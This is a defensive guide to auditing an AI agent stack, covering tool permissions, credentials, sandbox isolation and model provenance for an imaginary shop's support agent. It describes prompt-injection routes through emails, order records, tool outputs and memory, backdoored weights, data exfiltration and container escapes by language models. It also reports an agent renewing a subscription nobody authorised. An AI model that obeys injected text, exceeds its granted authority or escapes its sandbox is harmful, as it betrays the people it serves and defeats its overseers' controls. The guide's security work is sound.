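# Auditing an AI agent stack: isolation, model provenance and input filtering

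## What an agent stack is and what the three controls are for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that queries a database, runs a shell command or sends an email. The model only reads and produces text. Other software acts on that text, so a security audit has to cover that software too. The whole system, usually called the agent stack, consists of the model, the tools, the credentials the tools use to log in to other systems, the environment in which code runs, the data sources, and the harness, which is the program that passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

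The word "agent" has no settled definition, as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) acknowledges. This brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies the word to chat assistants that run code, browsing agents and coding agents, which need different security controls. An audit therefore has to start from what the particular agent can read and do.

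The auditor checks three baseline controls. Isolation restricts what the tools may do and where they run. Model provenance establishes that the model's weights, its learned numbers, are the ones the organisation approved. Input filtering screens for hostile text before the model acts on it.

### One request through the stack

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, runs Python code it has written, issues refunds and sends replies. The shop downloaded the agent's model from a public hub. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights for others to run. The agent reads 20,000 texts a day. One is from a customer who bought six glasses, found two broken and wants a refund for those two.

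1. The harness assembles the text that the model will read: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes kept from earlier conversations, and the email.
2. The model reads all of this as one long sequence and produces a request to call the order-lookup tool with her order number.
3. The harness recognises the request and runs the lookup with the shop's database credentials. The model has no connection to the database itself.
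4. The order record comes back as text, with prices, address and delivery note. The harness adds it to what the model has already read and runs the model again.
5. The model writes a few lines of Python to work out what two glasses cost after a discount. The harness runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's tools and code, and returns the answer.
6. The model requests a refund of that amount, and the payment tool issues it.
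7. The model drafts a reply, and the email tool sends it.

The model has run at least four times to handle one complaint, each time on a longer text. Each addition could contain text written by someone else.

The email is the obvious way in for an attacker, since anyone can send one. The order record in step 4 is easier to overlook. It looks like the shop's own data, but it contains strangers' text if customers can type a delivery note at checkout. Tools are another way in, particularly where the shop connects other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to external tools and data. A tool's output goes straight into the text that the model reasons over, so a compromised tool can both run malicious code and feed the model malicious instructions, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The notes in step 1 can carry an attack from one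 conversation into the next. If an attacker gets a false premise into the agent's memory, the agent may act on it long after the original email is gone.

The model file arrived before any of the emails. Someone may have altered the weights on their way to the shop, or the publisher's training may have introduced a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In either case, the model is already compromised at step 2.

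Most of these routes lead to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The brief traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The shop's rules and the customer's complaint both reach the model as words in a sequence, and the model has to infer which words carry authority from their content and any labels the harness adds. Some developers train their models to rank a system's instructions above text from users and third parties. This helps, but the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces.

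Injection is direct when a user types the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. In the brief's example of indirect injection, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that make the recipient's email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The distinction is less clear for the support agent, because its user is a customer and also a stranger. The label matters little here, since the agent should not give any customer's text the shop's authority, however it arrives.

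### What each control prevents and what it leaves open

Restricting tools and isolating the place where they run limits what a fooled agent can do. This control covers the tools' permissions, the sandbox and its egress (the network traffic allowed to leave it). The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection does limited harm in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. Suppose a hostile email takes over the support agent. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders, the payment tool refunds only the original card up to a fixed sum, and the sandbox has no route to the internet, the attacker gets very little. If the Python code runs in an environment that holds the database password and has an open network connection, the attacker may get every customer's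 address. The same limits also reduce the harm when the agent misreads an innocent request.

Misuse within the limits remains possible. A sandbox cannot distinguish a deserved €20 refund from one the model issued because of a dishonest email, and a patient fraudster can collect many of those. The agent also combines private data, strangers' text and outgoing mail, which makes its permissions harder to get right than those of an agent that lacks one of the three. The sandbox's protection also depends on its boundary having no holes, which somebody has to test.

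Provenance is the verifiable evidence of who produced a file and from what. Checking it should keep out a swapped or altered model. The shop computes a digest of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the digest recorded on the day of approval. If the publisher has signed the model, the shop can also check the signature. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), model signing lets a recipient confirm that the model came from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since. Neither check tests how the model behaves. A publisher can sign a model that has a backdoor, knowingly or because someone poisoned its training data, and the signature will still verify. A genuine model from an honest publisher can also follow an injected instruction, so this control does not protect against hostile emails.

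An input filter is software that analyzes the meaning of incoming text and blocks or flags suspected prompt injection. It is the only one of the three controls that tries to stop the hostile text itself, so people may rely on it too much. It will miss some attacks and flag some harmless mail, such as a message from an angry customer who writes "ignore what your colleague told me", which resembles an injection. It also checks only the text that the harness sends through it, so a filter on the incoming mailbox does not check a delivery note in the order record.

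### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The Frontier Model Forum divides system controls into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment tool might reject any refund above €50. If an attacker's email gets the model to request €5,000, the tool still rejects the request because it checks only the amount. A probabilistic control, usually a classifier, makes an estimate. It might score each email between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of injection and block any that score above 0.9. Whether an attack scores 0.95 or 0.6 depends on its phrasing and the classifier's training data.

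The two kinds need different evidence. To check the refund limit, the auditor requests a €50.01 refund on a test order and reads the code or configuration that rejects it. If the refund goes through, that is a fixable defect. A filter is expected to miss some attacks, and catching one proves almost nothing, so the auditor needs rates over many texts. Even a good rate applies only to the attacks in the test set, which an attacker who knows the filter has no reason to repeat.

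Isolation, permissions and digest comparison are deterministic. Whether to trust the publisher of a digest in the first place is a human judgement. Input filtering is probabilistic.

A deterministic control can still be wrong. The shop may have capped each refund but forgotten that the agent can issue ten in a row. MCP includes controls that let users allow or restrict an agent's access to particular tools for each task, but the brief similarly cautions that their security depends on disciplined implementation and that the protocol alone does not guarantee it.

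Because research on prompt injection is still maturing, the brief advises against relying on detection alone and favours limits outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulating the model's text cannot override them. It does not advise against using classifiers as well. Strict rules alone may make an agent much less useful (a support agent that could not read mail from strangers would be of no use to a shop), and classifiers can lower the success rate of attacks that the rules do not block. This combination seems right. However, the brief is based on discussions with security experts and gives no figures for how much either kind of control reduces attacks, so tests are needed to justify any particular filter or sandbox.

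The CaMeL design tries to provide a deterministic guarantee closer to the model. It converts the user's command into code in a restricted, Python-like language. A custom interpreter then runs the code, tracking where each piece of data came from and enforcing security policies so that untrusted data cannot change the commands. For the support agent, the command and the untrusted data arrive in the same email, so the shop would have to treat its own refund procedure as the command and everything the customer writes as data. This would not stop the customer from lying about how many glasses broke.

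### What the auditor checks against

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes two kinds of document for AI systems, the better known being its lists of top risks. The third version of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications appeared in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top five, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Excessive agency, which was sixth in the previous list, means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.

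OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection as the top LLM risk, but the thousands of real incidents it drew on for this edition do not support that ranking. By raw counts, prompt injection would not make the list at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be so, but the counts would look the same if attackers had found easier ways in. Either way, OWASP recommends designing the system to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

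OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. It covers risks specific to agents, including hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and privileges.

Both lists are meant to make people aware of risks, and nobody can pass or fail a system against an entry like "excessive agency". For testing systems, OWASP publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), whose version 1.0 has 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. A companion wiki lists suggested audit steps and evidence to collect for each requirement, and notes where the available tools are immature.

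An identifier such as v1.0-C9.4.3 gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. This one reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." For the support agent, the auditor would ask for the shop's schedule for replacing the agent's credentials, then compare it with the dates of the last few replacements. The requirement doesn't set an interval, so a schedule of one change every five years would technically meet it. The auditor has to say so when a system meets a requirement but still isn't secure.

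The version prefix matters because requirement numbers can change between versions. A pre-release preface, available in a partly Japanese edition titled *序文* ("Preface"), refers to 14 chapters, but the released standard has 12, so a requirement number in an older guide may point to different text or to none. OWASP does not change a version after releasing it, but version 1.01 is already in preparation, and an audit report that cites "C9.4.3" without a version will become ambiguous.

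The chapter titles of version 1.0 suggest where to look for each control:

| Control | AISVS 1.0 chapters | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions and isolation | 4 (infrastructure, configuration and deployment), 5 (access control and identity), 9 (orchestration and agentic security), 10 (MCP security) | Refund and lookup tools, Python sandbox, database credentials |
| Model provenance | 3 (model lifecycle and change control), 6 (supply chain security for models) | The weights from the public hub and every later replacement |
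| Input filtering | 2 (input validation), 10 (MCP security), 11 (adversarial robustness) | Emails, order records and other tool results |

Chapter 10 appears twice because its requirements include both authorisation for individual tools and screening of tool responses for indirect injection before they enter the model's context, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, security consultant Beard's account of the standard. Beard places tool isolation, agent identity and human approval for high-impact actions in chapter 9.

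AISVS does not cover ordinary weaknesses of web software, such as a flaw in the order-lookup page that has nothing to do with the model. OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard covers those, and the AISVS preface recommends applying the two together. AISVS also defines no method for assessing risk, so the auditor needs a separate way to reach a verdict from the failed requirements.

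Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1, which the standard calls "baseline", covers essential controls for every AI system, including internal tools and low-risk systems. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. The support agent writes to customers, handles their addresses and pays out money, so it should meet at least level 2. Isolation, provenance and filtering are a baseline in the sense that no agent of this kind should run without them, but meeting only the level 1 requirements for each would not be enough for the shop's agent.

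## Checking tool permissions and credentials

The damage a hijacked model can do depends on its tools and on the credentials those tools use. The auditor lists the tools, records what each can do, compares that with what the agent has used, and tries to make each tool do something it should refuse.

### Listing the tools

The list of tools has to come from the running system, because design documents describe the tools somebody meant to connect, and developers may have added others during testing and forgotten them. The harness sends the model a description of every available tool, so a captured request from the live agent shows every tool the model can call. MCP servers also return a list of their tools on request. The auditor should request it with the agent's own credential, because a server can offer different tools to different callers.

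Any tool missing from the shop's records is an audit finding. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks still in beta, also covers entire unrecorded servers, which it calls shadow MCP servers. Developers or researchers set them up for experiments, outside the organisation's security governance and often with default credentials.

For each tool, the auditor records the data it reads, the state it changes, whether it can communicate outward and whose credential it uses. Suppose the shop's documentation lists four tools and the captured request contains five:

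| Tool | Reads | Changes | Communicates outward | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Orders, addresses, delivery notes | Nothing | No | Shop's database account |
| Python | Whatever the sandbox holds | Files in the sandbox | Depends on the sandbox's network rules | None intended |
| Refund | Payment record of an order | Moves money | To the payment provider | Payment service key |
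| Send email | Text from the model | Nothing in the shop's records | To any address | Support mail account |
| Change delivery address | Customer record | Customer record | No | A developer's personal token |

The address tool is left over from a pilot. An attacker could use it to redirect somebody else's parcel.

The Python row is the hardest to fill in because it has to cover everything a script could do in that environment. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that defences which check an agent's declared tool calls do not cover scripts the agent writes and runs. If the sandbox contains the database password, the Python tool can do everything the lookup tool can, without its restrictions.

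When filling in the column for outward communication, an auditor can easily miss ways a tool could leak data. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool can pass stolen data to an attacker just by loading an image or offering a link for someone to click. Willison later described how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, so opening an email could send data to an outside website. The support agent's replies go to strangers by design, so the mail tool should send plain text only.

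### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the access its job requires. Suppose the database account behind the lookup tool can read and write every table, but three months of logs contain only reads of the orders and customers tables. The shop can replace that account with one that can only read those two tables.

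An unused permission may still be necessary. Logs from the spring won't show a permission that the agent needs only to handle returns in January, so the tool's owner should confirm that a permission is unnecessary before anyone removes it. An agent may also use a permission more than its task requires. A log entry showing that it looked up 400 orders while answering one email points to a missing limit, and possibly to an attack.

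The logs must be detailed enough for this comparison. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording at least who initiated the task, which agent acted, the tool action and its destination, any approval, and the result. If the shop's log holds only "refund issued", the auditor cannot complete this step and should report that as a finding.

Permissions also tend to grow between audits, which OWASP calls scope creep. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of those rules covered Python or another interpreter, which in practice allows almost any command.

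### Calling the tools directly

The auditor should then try to break the rules by calling the payment service without going through the model, using the agent's credential and a forbidden argument. The service should refuse the call. Asking the agent for a forbidden refund would mostly test the model, which might decline one request but comply with a reworded version.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious tool calls directly instead of relying on prompt injection to produce them, so the result depended mainly on the enforcement around the model. Some calls failed even with no defence in place because something they needed was missing. An auditor who tests this way could mistake such a failure for a refusal. Each forbidden call therefore needs a matching permitted call, with the same credential and order but an allowed argument, and the permitted call must succeed.

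For the support agent, the server should refuse all of these, using test accounts:

- a lookup of an order that belongs to another customer
- a refund of €50.01, when the limit is €50
- a refund to a card other than the one that paid
- a refund request that carries the order-lookup token
- any call with an expired or revoked token, or with one from the wrong issuer

The test passes only if the server's own log records the refusal and the order or balance is unchanged afterwards. An error message from the harness is not enough, since a script in the sandbox might reach the server without going through the harness. Ziv Karliner, who heads the vendor Pillar Security, similarly recommended in SC Media that teams verify that the system stops attempted violations, because a policy that an agent is merely expected to follow does not prevent them.

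The server has to enforce the rule because of an old problem in computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. Hempel and colleagues apply the term to an injected agent, which serves the attacker while staying within its own access. The refund request reaches the payment service with a valid credential and the correct format, and nothing in it shows whether it came from the shop's refund procedure or from a sentence in an email. The model's output cannot settle this, because the attacker has manipulated the model.

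The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* states that a model's request is never an authorisation decision. The server or a gateway in front of it must check the caller's identity, the token, and the permissions on each tool and resource.

Server-side rules can allow actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so a payment limit would not stop the renewal, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The server can catch this only if the credential is specific to the task or if new commitments need separate approval.

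### What a refund limit guarantees

If the payment service rejects refunds above €50 and limits the agent to 20 refunds an hour, an attacker with complete control of the model can take at most €1,000 an hour in refunds.

This holds only if the payment service enforces both limits. If the harness counts the refunds, starting a second copy for a busy weekend adds a second counter and doubles the possible loss. If the limits appear only in the model's instructions, the possible loss is unlimited.

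The auditor should also check how the limit measures an hour. A counter that resets on the hour allows 20 refunds at 10:59 and 20 more at 11:00, which is €2,000 in about two minutes. A rolling window, which counts refunds over the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. The limit should count refunds per agent identity rather than per token, since each new token would otherwise restart the count.

The total loss depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. At the limit of €1,000 an hour, the shop could lose €62,000 between 18:00 on Friday and 08:00 on Monday. A daily cap or an alert when the agent reaches its hourly limit would lower that figure. The figure covers only money that leaves through the refund tool, so if the same credential can create gift vouchers, the auditor has to add their value. An attacker who uses up the limit also blocks honest customers' refunds for the rest of the hour,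 so staff need a way to issue those by hand.

### Tokens and identities

A token is a string that a server accepts as proof of permission. Its scope is the set of actions it permits, its audience is the service that should accept it, and its lifetime is how long it works. The auditor reads all three from the live token, because the configuration may no longer match it. A token for the support agent that permits "all payment operations" for a year fails on scope and lifetime, even if the agent has only issued small refunds.

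The agent should have its own identity. If it shares a service account with the shop's nightly accounting job, an auditor cannot tell from the logs which of them read a customer's address, and revoking the agent's access also stops the accounting job. Using an employee's identity is worse. The identity vendor Auth0 gives the example of a vice-president of finance who wants an agent to check today's meetings and hands over a personal token, which also lets the agent read all of that person's email and documents.

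When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the server must identify both the agent and the user. OpenAI describes a way to do this with a chain of credentials. When work begins, the system creates a task token that identifies the agent's runtime and the person who started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action.

The support agent works for a different customer with every email. If the model supplies the customer number, a hostile email can make it supply someone else's. The harness should therefore identify the customer before the model runs and obtain a token for that customer alone. The lookup tool then takes the customer number from the token and ignores any number the model supplies. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the harness should also check that the email is genuine, or the shop should have customers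 log in before the agent discusses their orders.

The Center for Internet Security also warns against token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. That service then accepts a token meant for a different one, and its logs may not show that an intermediary made the call.

Revocation needs a separate test because stopping an agent does not cancel the tokens it has already obtained, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, as OpenAI notes. The auditor revokes the agent's access, repeats a permitted call until the server refuses it, and records how long that took. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. On those services, a revoked token works until it expires, so an attacker with a 24-hour token could use it for up to a day.

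The agent does not need to hold the credential. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends putting sensitive integrations behind tools with a fixed format. A separate process holds the credential outside the sandbox and makes the network call, while the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters. This is safer than a general-purpose proxy that adds a credential to whatever request the agent writes, because a compromised agent could send that request to the attacker with the credential attached. It is also less flexible, because every new integration needs its own tool.

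### MCP servers and skills that change after approval

An inventory describes the tools on the day of the audit. The provider of an MCP server can later change what the server offers, and an update may give a read-only connector write access. The risk is similar for skills, which are packaged sets of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

The auditor first checks that each server and skill comes from the publisher the organisation approved, since a familiar name is weak evidence of who published it. The auditor then checks that the organisation has pinned each version, meaning the configuration names one exact version and the system does not fetch a newer one by itself. OpenAI advises organisations to prefer skills they own, with known reviewers and dependencies, over uncurated downloads. It treats scanning as a useful addition that cannot replace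 this practice.

Tool descriptions need their own check because the model reads them, so a changed description can redirect the agent even if the tool's code stays the same. When the shop approves a server, it should save every tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The harness compares the live list with this baseline at each start and blocks anything new or different until someone reviews it. The Center for Internet Security likewise calls for capability baselines and for denying new capabilities by default. To test the control, the auditor alters one description on a test copy of the server, restarts the agent and checks that the altered tool is unavailable.

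Pinning can miss changes when another company hosts the server, because the operator can change the code without changing the description that the shop compares. Narrow credentials and limits at the shop's own services still apply.

The agent should not be able to approve its own tools. McKerchar suggests letting it propose a new integration as a change to a configuration file, which a person reviews before it takes effect. Where agents can install MCP servers or plugins on their own, he advises organisations to switch that ability off now.

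### Dangerous combinations

Tools that look reasonable alone may together create what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use text in the untrusted content to instruct it to fetch the data and send it out. Tools from different sources can give an agent all three without anyone intending it, and sometimes a single tool does. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues written by strangers, open private repositories and publish changes.

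Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and extends it from theft to harmful actions. Its three properties are:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three within a session. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

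The inventory makes the rule easy to apply. The support agent breaks the rule because it has all three properties: A from customers' emails and delivery notes, B from the order database, and C from refunds and replies.

Meta discusses a similar case, an assistant that manages a person's inbox. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would remove A (untrusted input), but a shop has to read mail from strangers. Removing B (access to private data) would leave the agent unable to discuss orders. The remaining option is to restrict C (changing state or communicating externally), so that the assistant writes only to trusted recipients or a person checks each draft.

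Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of the support agent, but the shop can instead limit what hostile text can make the agent do. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders and the mail tool replies only to that sender, a customer who succeeds with an injection gets only their own data. This prevents data theft, at least while the Python sandbox and the agent's saved notes hold no other customer's data. A stranger's text can still trigger refunds. Whether a hard limit at the payment service counts as "reliable validation" is a matter of judgement. It seems acceptable for refunds up to €50, because the shop knows the most it can lose, but larger refunds should go to a person.

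Meta assumes that a new session starts with an empty context, but the support agent's notes carry over from one session to the next, so the auditor should count them as untrusted input.

Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent with only B and C can still delete the wrong records.

### Deciding by where the data came from

The Rule of Two applies to the agent as a whole, while CaMeL checks each tool call separately, based on where its data came from. CaMeL uses a privileged model that reads only the trusted request and turns it into a program, and a quarantined model that has no tools and extracts values from the untrusted text.

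*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter running the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Just before a tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function receives the call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In the support agent, the quarantined model would extract the order number and the count of broken glasses from the email. A policy on the refund tool could require that the card number come from the order record. If a hostile email made the quarantined model output a different card number, that number's recorded source would be the email, and the policy would deny the refund. The shop can get this particular protection without CaMeL by building a refund tool that accepts no card number and always refunds the original card.

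In tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but also prevents agents from completing many harmless tasks. Hempel and colleagues tested it with policies enforced on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the model, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, against 47.0% without a defence. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. In a comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that the agent finished 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it completed 18 of 48 tasks with policy checks on, and attributes the low figure to data-flow rules so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

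All three works present rival designs, which gave the researchers little reason to tune CaMeL for their tests. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Part of the disagreement may come from whether CaMeL's policies were enabled. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) configured no policies, which left only the separation between plan and data. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, this setup lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Stronger models seem less hindered by having to plan before they see the data.

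The drop in completed tasks under the policies probably has more to do with their strictness than with CaMeL itself. Hempel and colleagues found a similar effect in their own system. It completed 42.7% of harmless tasks when it refused every action whose data it could not trace to a trusted source, and 85.1% when a second model judged those actions instead. With the second model, 2.7% of attacks succeeded. However, the second model is a probabilistic control, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded on another benchmark with a weaker agent model and an attacker who rewrote the injections to get past the system.

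CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included it in its request to the third, which treated the request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel stopped every attack in the researchers' tests. If the shop splits its agent into one that reads and one that issues refunds, the auditor must check what text passes between them.

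Few auditors will meet CaMeL in practice for now. McKerchar, writing after April 2026, found that no mainstream agent harness had adopted it.

### Human approval

Human approval could recover some of the tasks that strict rules block, but its value depends on whether the reviewer reads the request. Hempel and colleagues' tests did not include human approval.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself because most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of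 the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. These caveats don't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as easily, and the fall is consistent with habit. Willison pointed out that the classifier still misses 11% of the commands. He accepts that it is better than constant prompting, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

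Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to questions that are rare and substantive, or they may have stronger opinions about plans.

If a person had to approve every refund, the support agent's limit of 20 an hour would allow a prompt every three minutes. It makes more sense to let the payment service's limits handle refunds up to €50 and send only larger ones to a person. The approver should see the order, amount and destination from the actual call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

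The payment service must also enforce the approval. McKerchar recommends a short-lived token that is valid for exactly one transaction. The auditor can obtain approval for a €60 refund on a test order and try to use it for €600, which the service should refuse.

With the shop's permission, the auditor can also test the approvers, as Anthropic's study did. The auditor adds a few plainly unjustified refunds on test orders to the queue, some at the start of a shift and some near the end. If the approvers approve most of them, the shop should not count their approval as a control.

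## Checking the isolation of processes and files

The Python tool runs whatever script the model writes, so its limits depend on the environment where the script runs. The auditor must find out which files, processes and kernel that environment exposes, then run a test script inside it to see whether the restrictions hold.

### How a container isolates

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, disks and network hardware. Ordinary programs cannot use these directly. To open a file or start another program, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

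Many agent sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the machine but uses the same kernel as everything else on it. Linux builds containers from several separate mechanisms that developers added over time, as *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes.

The isolation check began with namespaces, which determine what a process can see. A script in the support agent's sandbox has its own list of processes, file tree and network interfaces. It cannot stop the harness, because the harness does not appear in its list of processes.

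Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources a process can use. If the shop sets a memory limit of 1 GB and a script tries to build an enormous list, the kernel kills the script before it can use up the machine's memory. Cgroups don't hide or protect data, but they keep one customer's email from stopping the service for other customers.

Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate permissions, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. A script that calculates the price of two glasses needs none of them. If the shop drops them all, even a process running as root inside the container cannot do these things.

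System-call filtering, called seccomp on Linux, limits which requests a process can make to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a simple script uses a small fraction of them. The kernel rejects a forbidden call before running the code that handles it, so the script can't reach a bug in that code.

The auditor has to check each mechanism separately because a container can look isolated when only some of them work. For example, a script might be able to list only the container's processes and still hold every Linux capability.

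### What the shared kernel leaves exposed

All containers on a machine share the same kernel. If a permitted system call has a bug, a process in one container may be able to take over the kernel and every other container. Filtering system calls reduces the amount of kernel code a script can reach, but the script still needs some of it.

Moore and Zenla found that container escapes usually involve an attack on the kernel. They list seven escapes from 2022 to 2024, at least one of which exploited a flaw in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, rather than in the kernel. The auditor should therefore record the versions of the kernel and the container runtime and compare them with published security fixes.

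*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that language models could escape containers through known weaknesses and misconfigurations. Newer models have since outperformed the ones first tested.

The damage from a sandbox escape depends on what else runs on the machine. If the shop's order database shares a machine with the Python sandbox, an attacker who controls the kernel can read every customer's address, even if access tokens are narrowly scoped. Sandboxes should run on machines that hold nothing else of value.

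Containers can also interfere with each other even when no process escapes its container. In a memory test, *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one workload for 80 minutes and added a competing neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. In ordinary containers, the workload slowed down because all the containers were waiting for the same kernel locks. In a small virtual machine, the workload started more slowly, but the neighbours then had no effect on it.

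### gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. One component, Sentry, answers most system calls itself, and another, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. This makes the host kernel harder to attack. It remains partly exposed because it still handles some calls, which is why *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out.

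Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that shares hardware between virtual machines, keeps these machines separate. A script that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to compromise the hypervisor, or the program that manages the virtual machine, to reach the host.

Firecracker is one of those managing programs. It creates microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, and it emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Kata can use Firecracker to create its virtual machines, so the two are not strict alternatives. Moore and Zenla tested Kata with a different manager, Dragonball.

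They compared all four choices on one machine, averaging five runs of each test. *Caging the Agents* (2026) adds figures for gVisor from a healthcare deployment of agents. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these results. Kubernetes, which appears there, is a widely used system for running containers across many machines.

| Choice | Boundary | Start-up (Moore and Zenla) | Measured overhead | Suitable use |
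|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (Docker) | Host kernel, shared | 0.57 s | The baseline for the other rows | Code that the organisation wrote and reviewed |
| gVisor | Second kernel running as a program; the host kernel handles some calls | 0.68 s | Moore and Zenla: processor speed within 1% of Docker, but 220 ms against 15 ms in a web-server test. *Caging the Agents*: 2–5 ms per new network connection, 20–40% on sequential file reads | Untrusted scripts with light file and network use |
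| Kata Containers | Own kernel in a virtual machine | 1.9 s | Moore and Zenla: processor speed within 1% of Docker, but clearly slower at compiling a Linux kernel | Untrusted code in existing container images, especially on Kubernetes |
| Firecracker microVM | Own kernel in a virtual machine with few emulated devices | 2.4 s | Moore and Zenla: half of Docker's processor speed | Services that give each short job its own virtual machine |

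The Firecracker row looks worse than it should. Moore and Zenla suspect that the software connecting Firecracker to containers did not use all four processors they had assigned, which would explain the halved speed. The start-up time covers both the virtual machine and the container inside it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a design that gives every agent job its own virtual machine, reports that Firecracker alone boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

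Small differences in the table mean little. Docker started in 0.38 seconds on the same hardware when Moore and Zenla booted the machine under another hypervisor. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists storage drivers, network modes and memory settings among the factors that change such results, so the shop should measure its own workload. Moore and Zenla also work for Edera, which makes a competing product.

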